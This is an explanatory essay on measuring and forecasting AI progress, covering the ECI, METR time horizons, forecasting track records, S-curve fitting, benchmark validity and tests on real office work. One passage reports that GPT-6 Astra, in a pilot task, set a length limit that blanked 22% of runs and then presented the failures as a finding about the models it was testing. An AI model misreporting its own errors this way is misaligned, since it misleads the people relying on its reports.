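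On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their recent training on these conditions, which may be why progress did not speed up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could also have missed a change in pace.

The three other measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. That makes these subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. Epoch AI therefore cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other subjects.

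In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic gave it access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check the estimate in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

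Public scores are at least consistent with it. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, a rate of about 27 ECI points a year, nearly twice the trend of 14. However, this estimate uses only two models, and the first score alone is uncertain by about 3 points either way.

### The objection that the units come from the model

We can say that progress doubled in speed only if a point on the scale represents the same amount of ability everywhere. The benchmark scores don't establish this, because the scale's units depend on the curve we assume relates ability to scores. On GPQA Diamond, using a different curve turned a slight slowdown into a speed-up.

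Joining benchmarks also requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. It isn't obvious why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should all behave this way. If the shapes can differ freely, the data determine little more than the order of the models. We could then stretch one part of the scale and squeeze another to turn a steady trend into an acceleration or a slowdown.

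The ECI and the time horizon show how much the choice of scale matters. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with their ability scale, with an R² of 0.85. The average yearly gain they found, 0.55 units, multiplies the horizon by about 7.6. Steady progress on the ability scale therefore appears as exponential growth when measured in hours.

If a model's ability were proportional to its horizon in hours, the 7.1-hour gain from Claude Opus 4.5 (4.9 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12.0 hours) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined. A logarithmic scale avoids this strange conclusion. It also has some justification, since a less skilled person often needs several times as long for the same task rather than a fixed number of extra minutes. But someone who cares about how much paid work a model can do might reasonably prefer the hours.

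### Whether new tests created the acceleration

The objection also concerns the choice of tests. Since 2024, designers have released many tests that require mathematics, coding and several steps of reasoning. Reasoning models are especially good at these, so adding them weights the scale towards what the newest models do best.

Benchmarks released since 2024 are also steeper, with an average slope about 1.5 times that of older ones in the ECI fit. In the example of the three models, suppose the hard test has a slope of 2 and the new model scores 88% on it instead of 50%. The models' abilities are then 0, 2 and 4, which is steady progress. An analyst who assumes a slope of 1 would get 0, 2 and 6 and conclude that progress had doubled in speed.

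The ECI fit estimates each slope from the data, so it should largely correct for this. But the correction relies on all the curves having the same shape. The penalty on large values also tends to hold down the steepest slopes. Without it, the fitted slopes for the newer tests are about twice as steep as those for the older ones. If the fit underestimates a test's slope, it will exaggerate the differences between the models on that test.

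METR's tasks could produce a similar effect. The shortest tasks are mostly single actions, while the longer ones require many actions in a row. Success on tasks with many steps rises more sharply as models improve, and the best models moved from the short tasks to the longer ones at about the time of the apparent acceleration. If the tasks do have this effect, the time horizon and the ECI may share a distortion, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

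This account also fits WeirdML, a single test that has a fairly low slope and showed no acceleration. Epoch AI's explanation, that developers had not trained their models for such conditions, fits equally well. A scale built only from benchmarks released before the first reasoning models could help distinguish the two explanations. If the acceleration disappeared on that scale, the objection would be much stronger. If it remained, new tests could not have caused it, though the older tests might still happen to favour reasoning models.

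GPQA Diamond comes close to being such a check, because its questions have not changed since 2023. Progress on it was much faster in 2024 than in the year before, whichever curve is used to convert the scores, and new tests can't explain the difference. Progress then slowed again. This is good evidence of a jump when reasoning models arrived, at least on problems that reward reasoning. The evidence that progress has been twice as fast ever since is weaker, because it depends more on the joined scales.

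### What the order of models can establish

If we trust only the order of the models, we can't use any figure for speed, including the 0.55 units a year, the doubling in 2024, METR's estimate for Anthropic and the statement that Claude Fable 5.2 was five months ahead of the trend. Counting records doesn't measure speed either. Thirteen reasoning models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026, but a developer can release one large improvement in a single model or spread it over five.

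The order does show that the best models kept improving while scores on older benchmarks stayed flat. On any scale that preserves the order, GPT-5 ranks above o1, and Claude Fable 5 ranks well above GPT-5. We can also still compare the sizes of some gaps. Since o1 lies between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the gap from GPT-4 to o1. We can't compare the gap from GPT-4 to o1 with the gap from o1 to GPT-5 in this way, because neither contains the other.

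Rankings of models with close scores are less reliable, because they depend on which tests the scale includes and how it weights them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 change places between the ECI and the time horizon, so their order is unreliable.

An analyst who knows only how models rank can still measure how many months other developers took to match a particular model. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ECI of 150. The first Chinese model rated above it was GLM-5.1, in April 2026, eight months later. GLM-5.1's 90% interval runs from 149.3 to 152.0, so it may not have been ahead. The first Chinese model whose whole interval was above 150 was Qwen3.7-Max, in May, which makes the lag a little over nine months.

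## Forecasting from an unfinished curve

Forecasters see only the first part of a benchmark's curve, and a straight line drawn through it can overestimate or underestimate later scores, depending on which part of the curve it is based on. In the earlier example of two invented benchmarks, the best model's ability rose at a constant rate. Scores on the easier benchmark rose from 40% in year 1 to 65% in year 2. A line through those points predicts an impossible 115% in year 4, but the actual score was 93%. Scores on the harder benchmark rose from 2% in year 0 to 5% in year 1. A line through those points predicts 14% in year 4, but the actual score was 53%. Someone who looked only at the flat top of the easier benchmark's curve, where the yearly gain had shrunk to 4 points, might have concluded that AI was about to stop improving.

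People have made all three mistakes with real benchmarks.

### MATH and MMLU, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, paid for forecasts of the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two image and video tests. The forecasts came from Hypermind, a platform that rewards professional forecasters for accuracy. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) and its sequel, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), compared the forecasts with the actual scores.

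| Benchmark and target date | Forecast made | Record at the time (%) | Forecast (%) | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 2021 | 6.9 | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 2021 | 44 | 57.1 | 68 |
| MATH, June 2023 | 2021 | 6.9 | 21 | 69.6 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | July 2022 | 68 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Every forecast in the table was too low. The forecasters had also given probabilities for a range of scores, and both 2022 results fell in the far tails. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range they could enter, but that doesn't explain the whole error. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 MATH scores with no limit on the range. The 2022 score of 50.3% was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

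The shape of the curve explains only part of this error, although a straight line through the slow start would produce an error of this kind. In log-odds, the forecasters expected MATH scores to rise by 0.7 units in the first year, but the scores rose by 2.6. Nearly all of the rise came from one model, Google's Minerva, which took the record from about 7% to 50%. Its result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. Had it come out a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

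Some forecasts were too low, but progress was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected on a test of recognising images altered to fool the model.

The next year's forecasts were better. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, after Minerva. The 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly again on MMLU, though not on MATH. In a separate tournament, people with strong general forecasting records initially gave only a 5% chance that the top MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, apparently because they hadn't heard about Minerva. The record passed 55% a year early, which shows that an out-of-date starting score can harm a forecast as much as a bad method.

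### The wall of late 2024, and the forecasts for 2025

By December 2024, many people thought the curve had flattened. Willison (2024), in *19th December 2024*, summarised an essay in which three AI researchers described a new dominant narrative that "model scaling is dead". The argument was that no developer had made a convincing leap since GPT-4 by training larger models on more data. The next day OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems on which the previous record was 2%.

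The claim may have been right about scaling, but it was a poor basis for forecasting scores because o3's gains came largely from a different source of progress, training the model to reason at length before answering.

o3 arrived in the middle of a forecasting survey. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The median FrontierMath forecast among those who answered before o3, for a date a year away, was out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the final results:

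| Benchmark | Record at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The OSWorld miss is larger in points than the one on SWE-bench Verified, but the two misses are about the same size in log-odds (0.57 and 0.55).

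The Cybench forecast was the worst, at 20 points too low. Some respondents thought developers would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test, and others expected the test to be hard. Part of the error also came from bad data. The survey gave the record as 35% because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for o1. If the forecasters had expected the same gain in log-odds from 45%, their median would have been 71%, and the error would have been nearly halved.

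The SWE-bench Verified forecast clearly overshot by extrapolating from the steep part of the curve. Some respondents predicted about 90%, arguing that scores typically rise quickly to saturation once they start climbing. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, overshot in the same way. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. In log-odds, the actual gain was about a sixth of the predicted gain.

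Epoch AI found the shortfall on SWE-bench Verified slightly puzzling. It doubted that faulty tasks had capped scores at 80%, because other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10%. Together, the many models it had run had also solved 87% of the tasks, though no single model had solved that many. OpenAI's audit later found serious faults in a larger share of the tasks than those analyses had.

### Whether experts still guess too low

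The 2025 respondents were mostly early in their careers and found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI progress. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. A typical researcher might have guessed lower, so the results don't show that experts in general have stopped underestimating AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been "somewhat too bullish" about the 2025 benchmark scores. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, she registered new forecasts. Within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

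She also forecast an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of 169 for the end of 2026, which amounted to extending the recent trend of 15.5 points a year from a record of 154. The record was 174 by mid-November. She thought an ECI of 169 corresponded to about 85% on the main part of FrontierMath, but she expected nearer 80% because progress slows near saturation. The ECI formula already includes that slowdown, so lowering the forecast to 80% only makes sense if something else, such as faulty questions, also holds scores down.

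AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a new survey whose results aren't due until the end of the year. The record so far suggests that forecasters no longer generally guess too low, but are still slow to account for changes in the pace of progress. In 2025, they did well when they had a recent score to start from and the trend held.

### Extending a trend in ability

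Forecasting a model's ability instead of its score avoids the bends at the floor and ceiling. Ho and colleagues tested this by fitting a straight line to the abilities of the best models released before September 2024 and comparing it with the models released over the following year. Those models were slightly above the line.

They had picked the starting date to make the test as hard as possible. The first reasoning models appeared that month, and every model that set a new record in the test period was a reasoning model. A slight miss in those conditions is encouraging, but this is a single trial, and it tested only the risk of forecasting too low. A line fitted just before a slowdown would have been too high.

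A small error in forecasting ability can also produce a large error in the predicted score. On OTIS Mock AIME, the school competition problems, log-odds rise by about 0.36 for each ECI point. If a forecast is 3 ECI points too low, which is less than three months of progress at the recent rate, it will predict 50% when the real score is 75%. On a saturated test, the same error would barely change the predicted score.

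### Fitting an S-curve too early

It seems natural to fit an S-curve to the early scores and read off where it levels out. The trouble is that the early scores contain almost no information about the ceiling. Well before the midpoint, an S-curve is nearly an exponential curve, and a high ceiling with a late midpoint gives almost the same exponential as a low ceiling with an early one. Here are two logistic curves with the same steepness:

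| Year | Ceiling 40%, midpoint at year 2.0 | Ceiling 95%, midpoint at year 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 20.0 | 28.1 |
| 3 | 32.7 | 62.1 |
| 4 | 38.1 | 85.0 |

After a year the curves differ by less than a point. On a test of 200 questions, a score of 8% has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so nobody could tell which curve the models were on. Three years later the curves are 47 points apart.

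S-curves fitted to METR's time horizon disagree about the inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow. METR's own fit put it far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and got 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

The forecast depends heavily on which errors the fit minimises. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the time horizon, whereas METR's trend line minimises errors in its logarithm. Measured in minutes, the error on GPT-2 or GPT-3.5 is tiny whichever curve is fitted, so the last few models almost entirely determine Ge and colleagues' curve. They acknowledge that their error figures can't be compared fairly with METR's. They also say that continued exponential growth is plausible, and that they wanted to show how fragile the forecasts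 are, not to make a rigorous one.

A logistic curve levels out at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted inflection with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the curve had to level out below about four and a half hours. METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. METR has changed its tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander shows that the next model after the analysis broke away from the fitted curve. He compares the case to official forecasts of solar power, which repeatedly predicted that growth was about to level off.

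Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a model's time horizon is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. When the first flattens, the second can keep the product growing, so a series of S-curves can look like one exponential until the breakthroughs stop. Their fit put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026 and diverged from METR's trend from about July. METR added no models to its time horizon page between May and October, so this forecast hasn't been properly tested. The ECI rose by more than 11 points between June and November, which doesn't look like a plateau, but the ECI doesn't measure time horizons.

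If we don't know what drives a trend, Alexander suggests assuming it will last about as long again as it already has. Counting from 2019, this rule gives a 22% chance that rapid AI progress ends within two years. But the answer depends on when the trend began. Counting from the first reasoning models in September 2024, the chance is about 54%. The rule also can't apply to a single benchmark, because its scores must flatten at the ceiling however long they have been rising.

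### Fits that levelled off below 80%, and a test for slowing

Fitting an S-curve after the midpoint is safer, but the fitted ceiling can still be wrong. An independent analyst fitted logistic and cumulative normal curves to the scores on four leaderboards to estimate the share of tasks that no model could ever solve. All the fits levelled off below 80%, which would mean that more than 20% of the tasks were unsolvable. The analyst doubted this and thought it more likely that progress had slowed, which would lower the fitted ceiling.

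A model from Anthropic later scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which the analyst also examined. That is also well above 83.6%, which would have been the ceiling if no model could pass the 82 tasks that OpenAI judged seriously faulty in its audit. The model missed only about 30 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 51 of those 82, perhaps with help from leaked solutions. A forecaster who had treated either figure as a firm limit would have been wrong by more than 10 points.

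The analyst proposed turning the fitting problem into a test for a slowdown. If task lengths on a benchmark follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as they seem to on SWE-bench Verified, and models' time horizons grow at a steady exponential rate, scores should follow the cumulative normal curve. That curve is symmetrical, so the climb from 16% to 50% takes as long as the climb from 50% to 84%. If each climb would take a year at the steady rate, but progress slows to half speed at the midpoint, the second climb takes two years. This stretches the upper half of the curve, giving it a fat right-hand tail.

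GPQA Diamond is a convenient benchmark for this test. If the attainable range runs from the score expected from guessing to 100%, GPT-4 had covered 14% of it in March 2023. The record passed 50% of the range 15 to 18 months later, between June and September 2024. In the scores given earlier, it passed 86%, which is as far above the midpoint as 14% is below it, between 3 and 17 months after that. These dates show no sign of a fat tail, but with so few dated records, the test could easily miss a moderate slowdown.

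A fat tail wouldn't prove that progress had slowed, either, because the curve would also stretch if a few tasks were very hard, some answer keys were wrong or developers lost interest. The analyst expected the signal to be weak and suggested combining several benchmarks, which would reduce random noise but wouldn't correct a fault that most benchmarks share.

### A worked forecast for OSWorld

A better approach is to assume several ceilings and rates of progress, and to see which of them matter. The procedure has five steps:

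1. Fix the floor and choose two or more plausible ceilings.
2. Convert the dated records to log-odds and work out the yearly gain.
3. Extend it at that rate, at half the rate and at twice the rate.
4. Add a chance of a sudden jump.
5. Convert the results back to scores and write them down, with their probabilities, before the outcome is known.

OSWorld, the test of ordinary computer tasks, is a good example because the 2025 survey recorded what people knew at the time. The best score was 12.24% in April 2024 and 24.5% at the end of that year. The tasks are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, so the floor is 0%. Computer science students completed 72.4% of the tasks, but models could exceed this human baseline, so the example uses ceilings of 100% and 85%.

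With a ceiling of 100%, the two scores have log-odds of −1.97 and −1.13. The gain of 0.84 in eight months is about 1.27 a year. Adding 1.27 to −1.13 gives 0.14, or a projected score of 54% at the end of 2025. The jump in the example is 1.8 log-odds units, the size of o3's gain on ARC-AGI-1.

| Rate of progress in 2025 | Ceiling 100% | With a jump | Ceiling 85% | With a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
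| Half the 2024 rate | 38% | 79% | 37% | 70% |
| Same as 2024 | 54% | 87% | 51% | 77% |
| Twice the 2024 rate | 80% | 96% | 72% | 83% |

The actual score was 72.6%. A straight line through the two raw scores would have predicted 43%, so converting to log-odds removed about a third of the error. The rest of the error arose because progress was faster than in 2024, at 2.1 log-odds units a year, assuming a ceiling of 100%.

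The table still needs probabilities. A jump might get 20%, since about a fifth of the curves in the study by Ott and colleagues had a late burst. That figure is a share of whole curves, though, not a yearly rate. If the middle rate gets half the remaining weight and the other two get a quarter each, the median forecast is 54%, with a 40% chance of a score at least as high as the real one. Sensible weights are easier to choose when the answer is already known, which is why the last step matters.

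The choice of ceiling changes the central forecast by only 3 points, because the curve is still far from either limit. The rate of progress matters far more, but it is hard to estimate from two scores. Sampling error alone makes the rate uncertain by about 0.3 units a year. The two systems also received information about the screen in different forms, so some of the 2024 gain may have come from the harness.

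The survey's median of 60% was closer to the result than the 54% from this calculation. Binksmith and colleagues note that computer use had been getting more attention since October 2024, when Anthropic released a tool that let developers build on it. A forecaster who knew that had good reason to give the faster rate more weight.

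## Judging what a benchmark trend says about general capability

A forecaster who had predicted the 72.6% score on OSWorld exactly would still have had to decide what it meant for office work. That requires inferring a skill (operating a computer) from the score, and then inferring general capability, or the ability to do a whole job, from that skill.

A benchmark score reflects a model's skill only if the test has construct validity. The answer key has to be correct, gains have to carry over to new questions, and the questions have to represent the skill fairly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of questions that don't. The AIME, a math competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

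We can infer general capability from skill at a benchmark's tasks if other tasks need the same underlying ability, or if a job consists mostly of tasks like those on the test. The inference also depends on working conditions, because a benchmark item usually comes with everything needed to solve it, whereas an employee often has to find out what the task is.

### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

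Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even in unrelated subjects. This is the main reason to think benchmarks reflect something general. Greg Burnham measured the pattern in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models.

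The first component accounted for about half of the variance, and all its weights were positive. Very different tests had similar weights: 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (science questions), 0.28 for OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) and 0.27 for Balrog (a set of games).

To see roughly what "half" means, suppose that 20 benchmarks have equally variable scores and that every pair has the same correlation, r. The first component's share of the variance is then (1 + 19r)/20. This share is 5% if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and reaches 50% when r is about 0.47. That correlation is substantial, but a model could still easily be good at one thing and poor at another. Burnham also had to fill in missing scores using those of models with similar results, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

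He considers two explanations. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. If a developer pays chemists to write chemistry problems for training and lawyers to write legal ones, scores in both subjects will rise with each new model. The scores will therefore be correlated, even if neither kind of training helped with the other subject.

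The two worlds produce much the same benchmark scores. In the deep world, rising scores are good evidence that models have also improved at tasks nobody has tested, whereas in the contingent world they are good evidence only for the kinds of task that developers have trained for. Burnham thinks progress could still be broad in the contingent world, as long as developers can continue to afford each improvement.

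The second component is slight evidence for separate abilities, though it was only borderline significant. It has high weights on tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights on tests of video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

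Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude's advantage in software engineering has persisted, but that the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 came within a point of their overall ECI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the opposite strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. That gap equals about five months of progress at the recent rate, which is small compared with how far the best models have advanced in both subjects since 2024.

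### Model size and the choice of tests

Scores may also be correlated because some models are much bigger than others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from a public leaderboard. Using the standard statistical method, Kearns found one dominant factor, but it appeared to be mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size affects several abilities, which in turn affect scores. This model no longer had a dominant factor, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on size and performance.

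A bigger model may really be better at most things, but a correlation across models of very different sizes is weak evidence that training in one subject helps with another. Researchers also disagree about how many underlying factors explain the differences in models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one.

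The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. The essay *General capability* describes benchmarks as "substantially endogenous to the models". Designers pick tasks that seem just out of reach for current models, and developers then train for them. A component that summarises such tests could miss abilities that neither group has thought about.

Burnham suggests looking for an unusual test that models can't have trained on and seeing whether its scores follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. On Epoch AI's podcast, he mentioned the idea of using a newly released video game.

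Epoch AI has since tried something close to this with the strategy card game Slay the Spire and its 2026 sequel. It reports that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of runs of the original at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the model won 17% of runs of the original and 35% of runs of the sequel, where the hardest setting is easier. At those hardest settings, top human players win an estimated 85% of runs of the original and 95% of runs of the sequel. The sequel result suggests that the model wasn't relying only on what it had read about the old game, but the two games are still fairly similar. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski doubted on the podcast that success at a new video game would reveal much about how well a model would do low-level administrative work.

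### What benchmarks tend to leave out

Bean and colleagues reviewed whether language-model benchmarks measure what their makers intend. They searched 46,114 conference papers published up to 2024 and selected 445 that introduced such a benchmark. For each benchmark, 29 experts then recorded how its makers defined its subject, chose its tasks and scored the answers.

| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
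|---|---|
| The makers define what they are measuring | 78.2% |
| Scoring relies at least partly on exact matches | 81.3% |
| Scoring relies only on exact matches | 40.7% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| The makers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The makers give evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

When benchmark makers did define what they were testing, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two tests of it could rank the same models differently even if neither test contains a mistake.

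Grading by exact match is easy and consistent, but it only works for questions with one short correct answer. This excludes much professional work, such as deciding whether a report is persuasive, and models may have improved less at that work.

The review doesn't include tests that companies and research groups have published since 2024. Some of its percentages also depend on the reviewers' judgement. Two experts who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (average kappa was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

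### Ability that varies from task to task

We can't assume that an AI model that excels at hard tasks can also do tasks that most people find easy. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that a model had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best score for reading analogue clocks was 50.1%.

The mathematics half of this comparison is out of date. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and has helped solve long-standing open problems. The clock score is older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it describes models from early 2026 or before and may be out of date too. Running the clock test on a current model would show whether the weakness remains.

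AI models' specific weaknesses change quickly, but their abilities are still uneven. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. After using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, he judged it "almost" there. He found that it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though simple errors were no longer the main problem. This is one user's impression, but he judged finished work that most benchmarks don't cover.

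### Code that passes the tests but fails the review

A more direct check is to compare scores with the judgement of people who do the work. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) does this for SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair benchmark. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 fixes by five AI models, covering 95 tasks. They also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. Nobody told the maintainers who had written each fix.

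The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, which shows how much such decisions vary. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a rate of 34% would get an adjusted 50%. The adjusted rate was still about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average (standard error 2.7), compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests.

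Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR counted every fix that failed the automatic tests as unacceptable. Although OpenAI found faulty tests, maintainers who reviewed failed fixes for 27 tasks found a valid fix for only one of those tasks.

The models may be capable of more than half of the work, because they had a single attempt, while programmers normally revise their code after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

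The evidence that the benchmark overstated the rate of improvement is weaker. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. So SWE-bench Verified clearly overstated how many fixes were ready to use, but it may not have overstated the rate of improvement by much.

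A benchmark can also miss improvement. Claude Opus 4 passed the automatic tests on 60 of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, a very small difference. METR found that Sonnet 4.5 had improved mostly in code quality, which those tests don't measure.

### Testing models on a research organisation's own work

Fixing a bug is still a fairly well-defined task. Epoch AI tested six models on 11 more open-ended tasks based on its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short reports and planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

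*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would hand over a task only to a model that met all of them. The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

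A model that scores 65% on a benchmark may be able to automate much less than 65% of the work the benchmark covers. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten only about 1% of the time. To meet all ten half the time, it would need a 93% chance of meeting each one. Real requirements aren't independent, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but they show how scores can rise for years before anyone can stop checking the work. Partial success is still useful to someone willing to correct it. According to Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task.

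In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for employees, although two had the highest ECI scores of any model. This is good evidence that a record ECI doesn't mean a model can replace an employee, but poor evidence about how fast models are improving, because a model that improved from 65% to 90% would still fail.

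The choice of tasks may also make the models look slightly worse than they are. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If all tasks counted equally, adding the chart task back with a score of 100% would raise the 65% average to about 68%. The 11 tasks come from a single organisation, so they can't represent office work in general.

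### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

Burnham defends benchmarks by arguing that people expect too much from them. He argues that, short of outright cheating, a model that solves a test's questions will also solve similar ones. He would report that result and let readers decide how much it matters for their own work. On this view, a saturated test shows that models can now do a whole class of tasks.

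Adamczewski agrees that benchmarks remain useful, but he notes that nobody knows exactly which tasks count as similar to those in a benchmark. His example is GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from many occupations. OpenAI presented it as a possible early indicator of automation, but he saw no matching change in the productivity statistics.

Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* gives the example of an account manager who has to prepare a quote for a client, using standards found on the web and a spreadsheet of prices. Burnham thinks a high score on GDPval shows that models can take on self-contained tasks like this, but not that they can do the account manager's job, which also involves dealing with clients and working out what they need.

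Adamczewski also admits that GPQA misled him. In 2020, he would have expected an AI that could answer half of such questions correctly to have much larger effects on the economy and society than models had when they reached that level in spring 2024. Burnham replies that AI has already attracted enormous investment and growing revenue, so people who thought the scores signaled something important may have been right about that but wrong about the timing. Both accounts suggest that GPQA was a better guide to the direction of progress than to its practical effects.

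### Does GPQA show "PhD-level science"?

People often describe a high GPQA score as "PhD-level science". The full benchmark has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to the abstract reproduced by LLM Stats, people who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised.

Most recent scores are for the Diamond subset, and sources differ on its human baseline. Artificial Analysis uses the 65% figure for Diamond as well, but LabIndex, a compilation of benchmark data, puts experts at 81.3%. The best models score above 95%, so they beat both baselines. They do so in all three sciences, whereas skilled people did poorly outside their own field.

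Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score on GPQA Diamond is fairly good evidence that it can answer questions of this kind, with two reservations. First, the model got only nine of the 198 questions wrong when Vals AI tested it, but LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of them, or 16, may be invalid. If the estimate is right, the model gave the official answer to at least seven invalid questions, perhaps because it guessed what the author meant or had seen the answer before. Second, choosing from four options is easier than producing an answer without them. A fresh set of questions that required written answers would test both reservations.

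A high GPQA score is much weaker evidence that a model can do science than that it can answer science questions. A PhD student has to find a question worth asking, design a way to answer it and work out what went wrong when the experiment fails. GPQA has no tasks of that kind. When Epoch AI tested leading models on tasks from its own work, they were weakest at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Those tasks are closer to research than a multiple-choice exam is, though they were not laboratory science.

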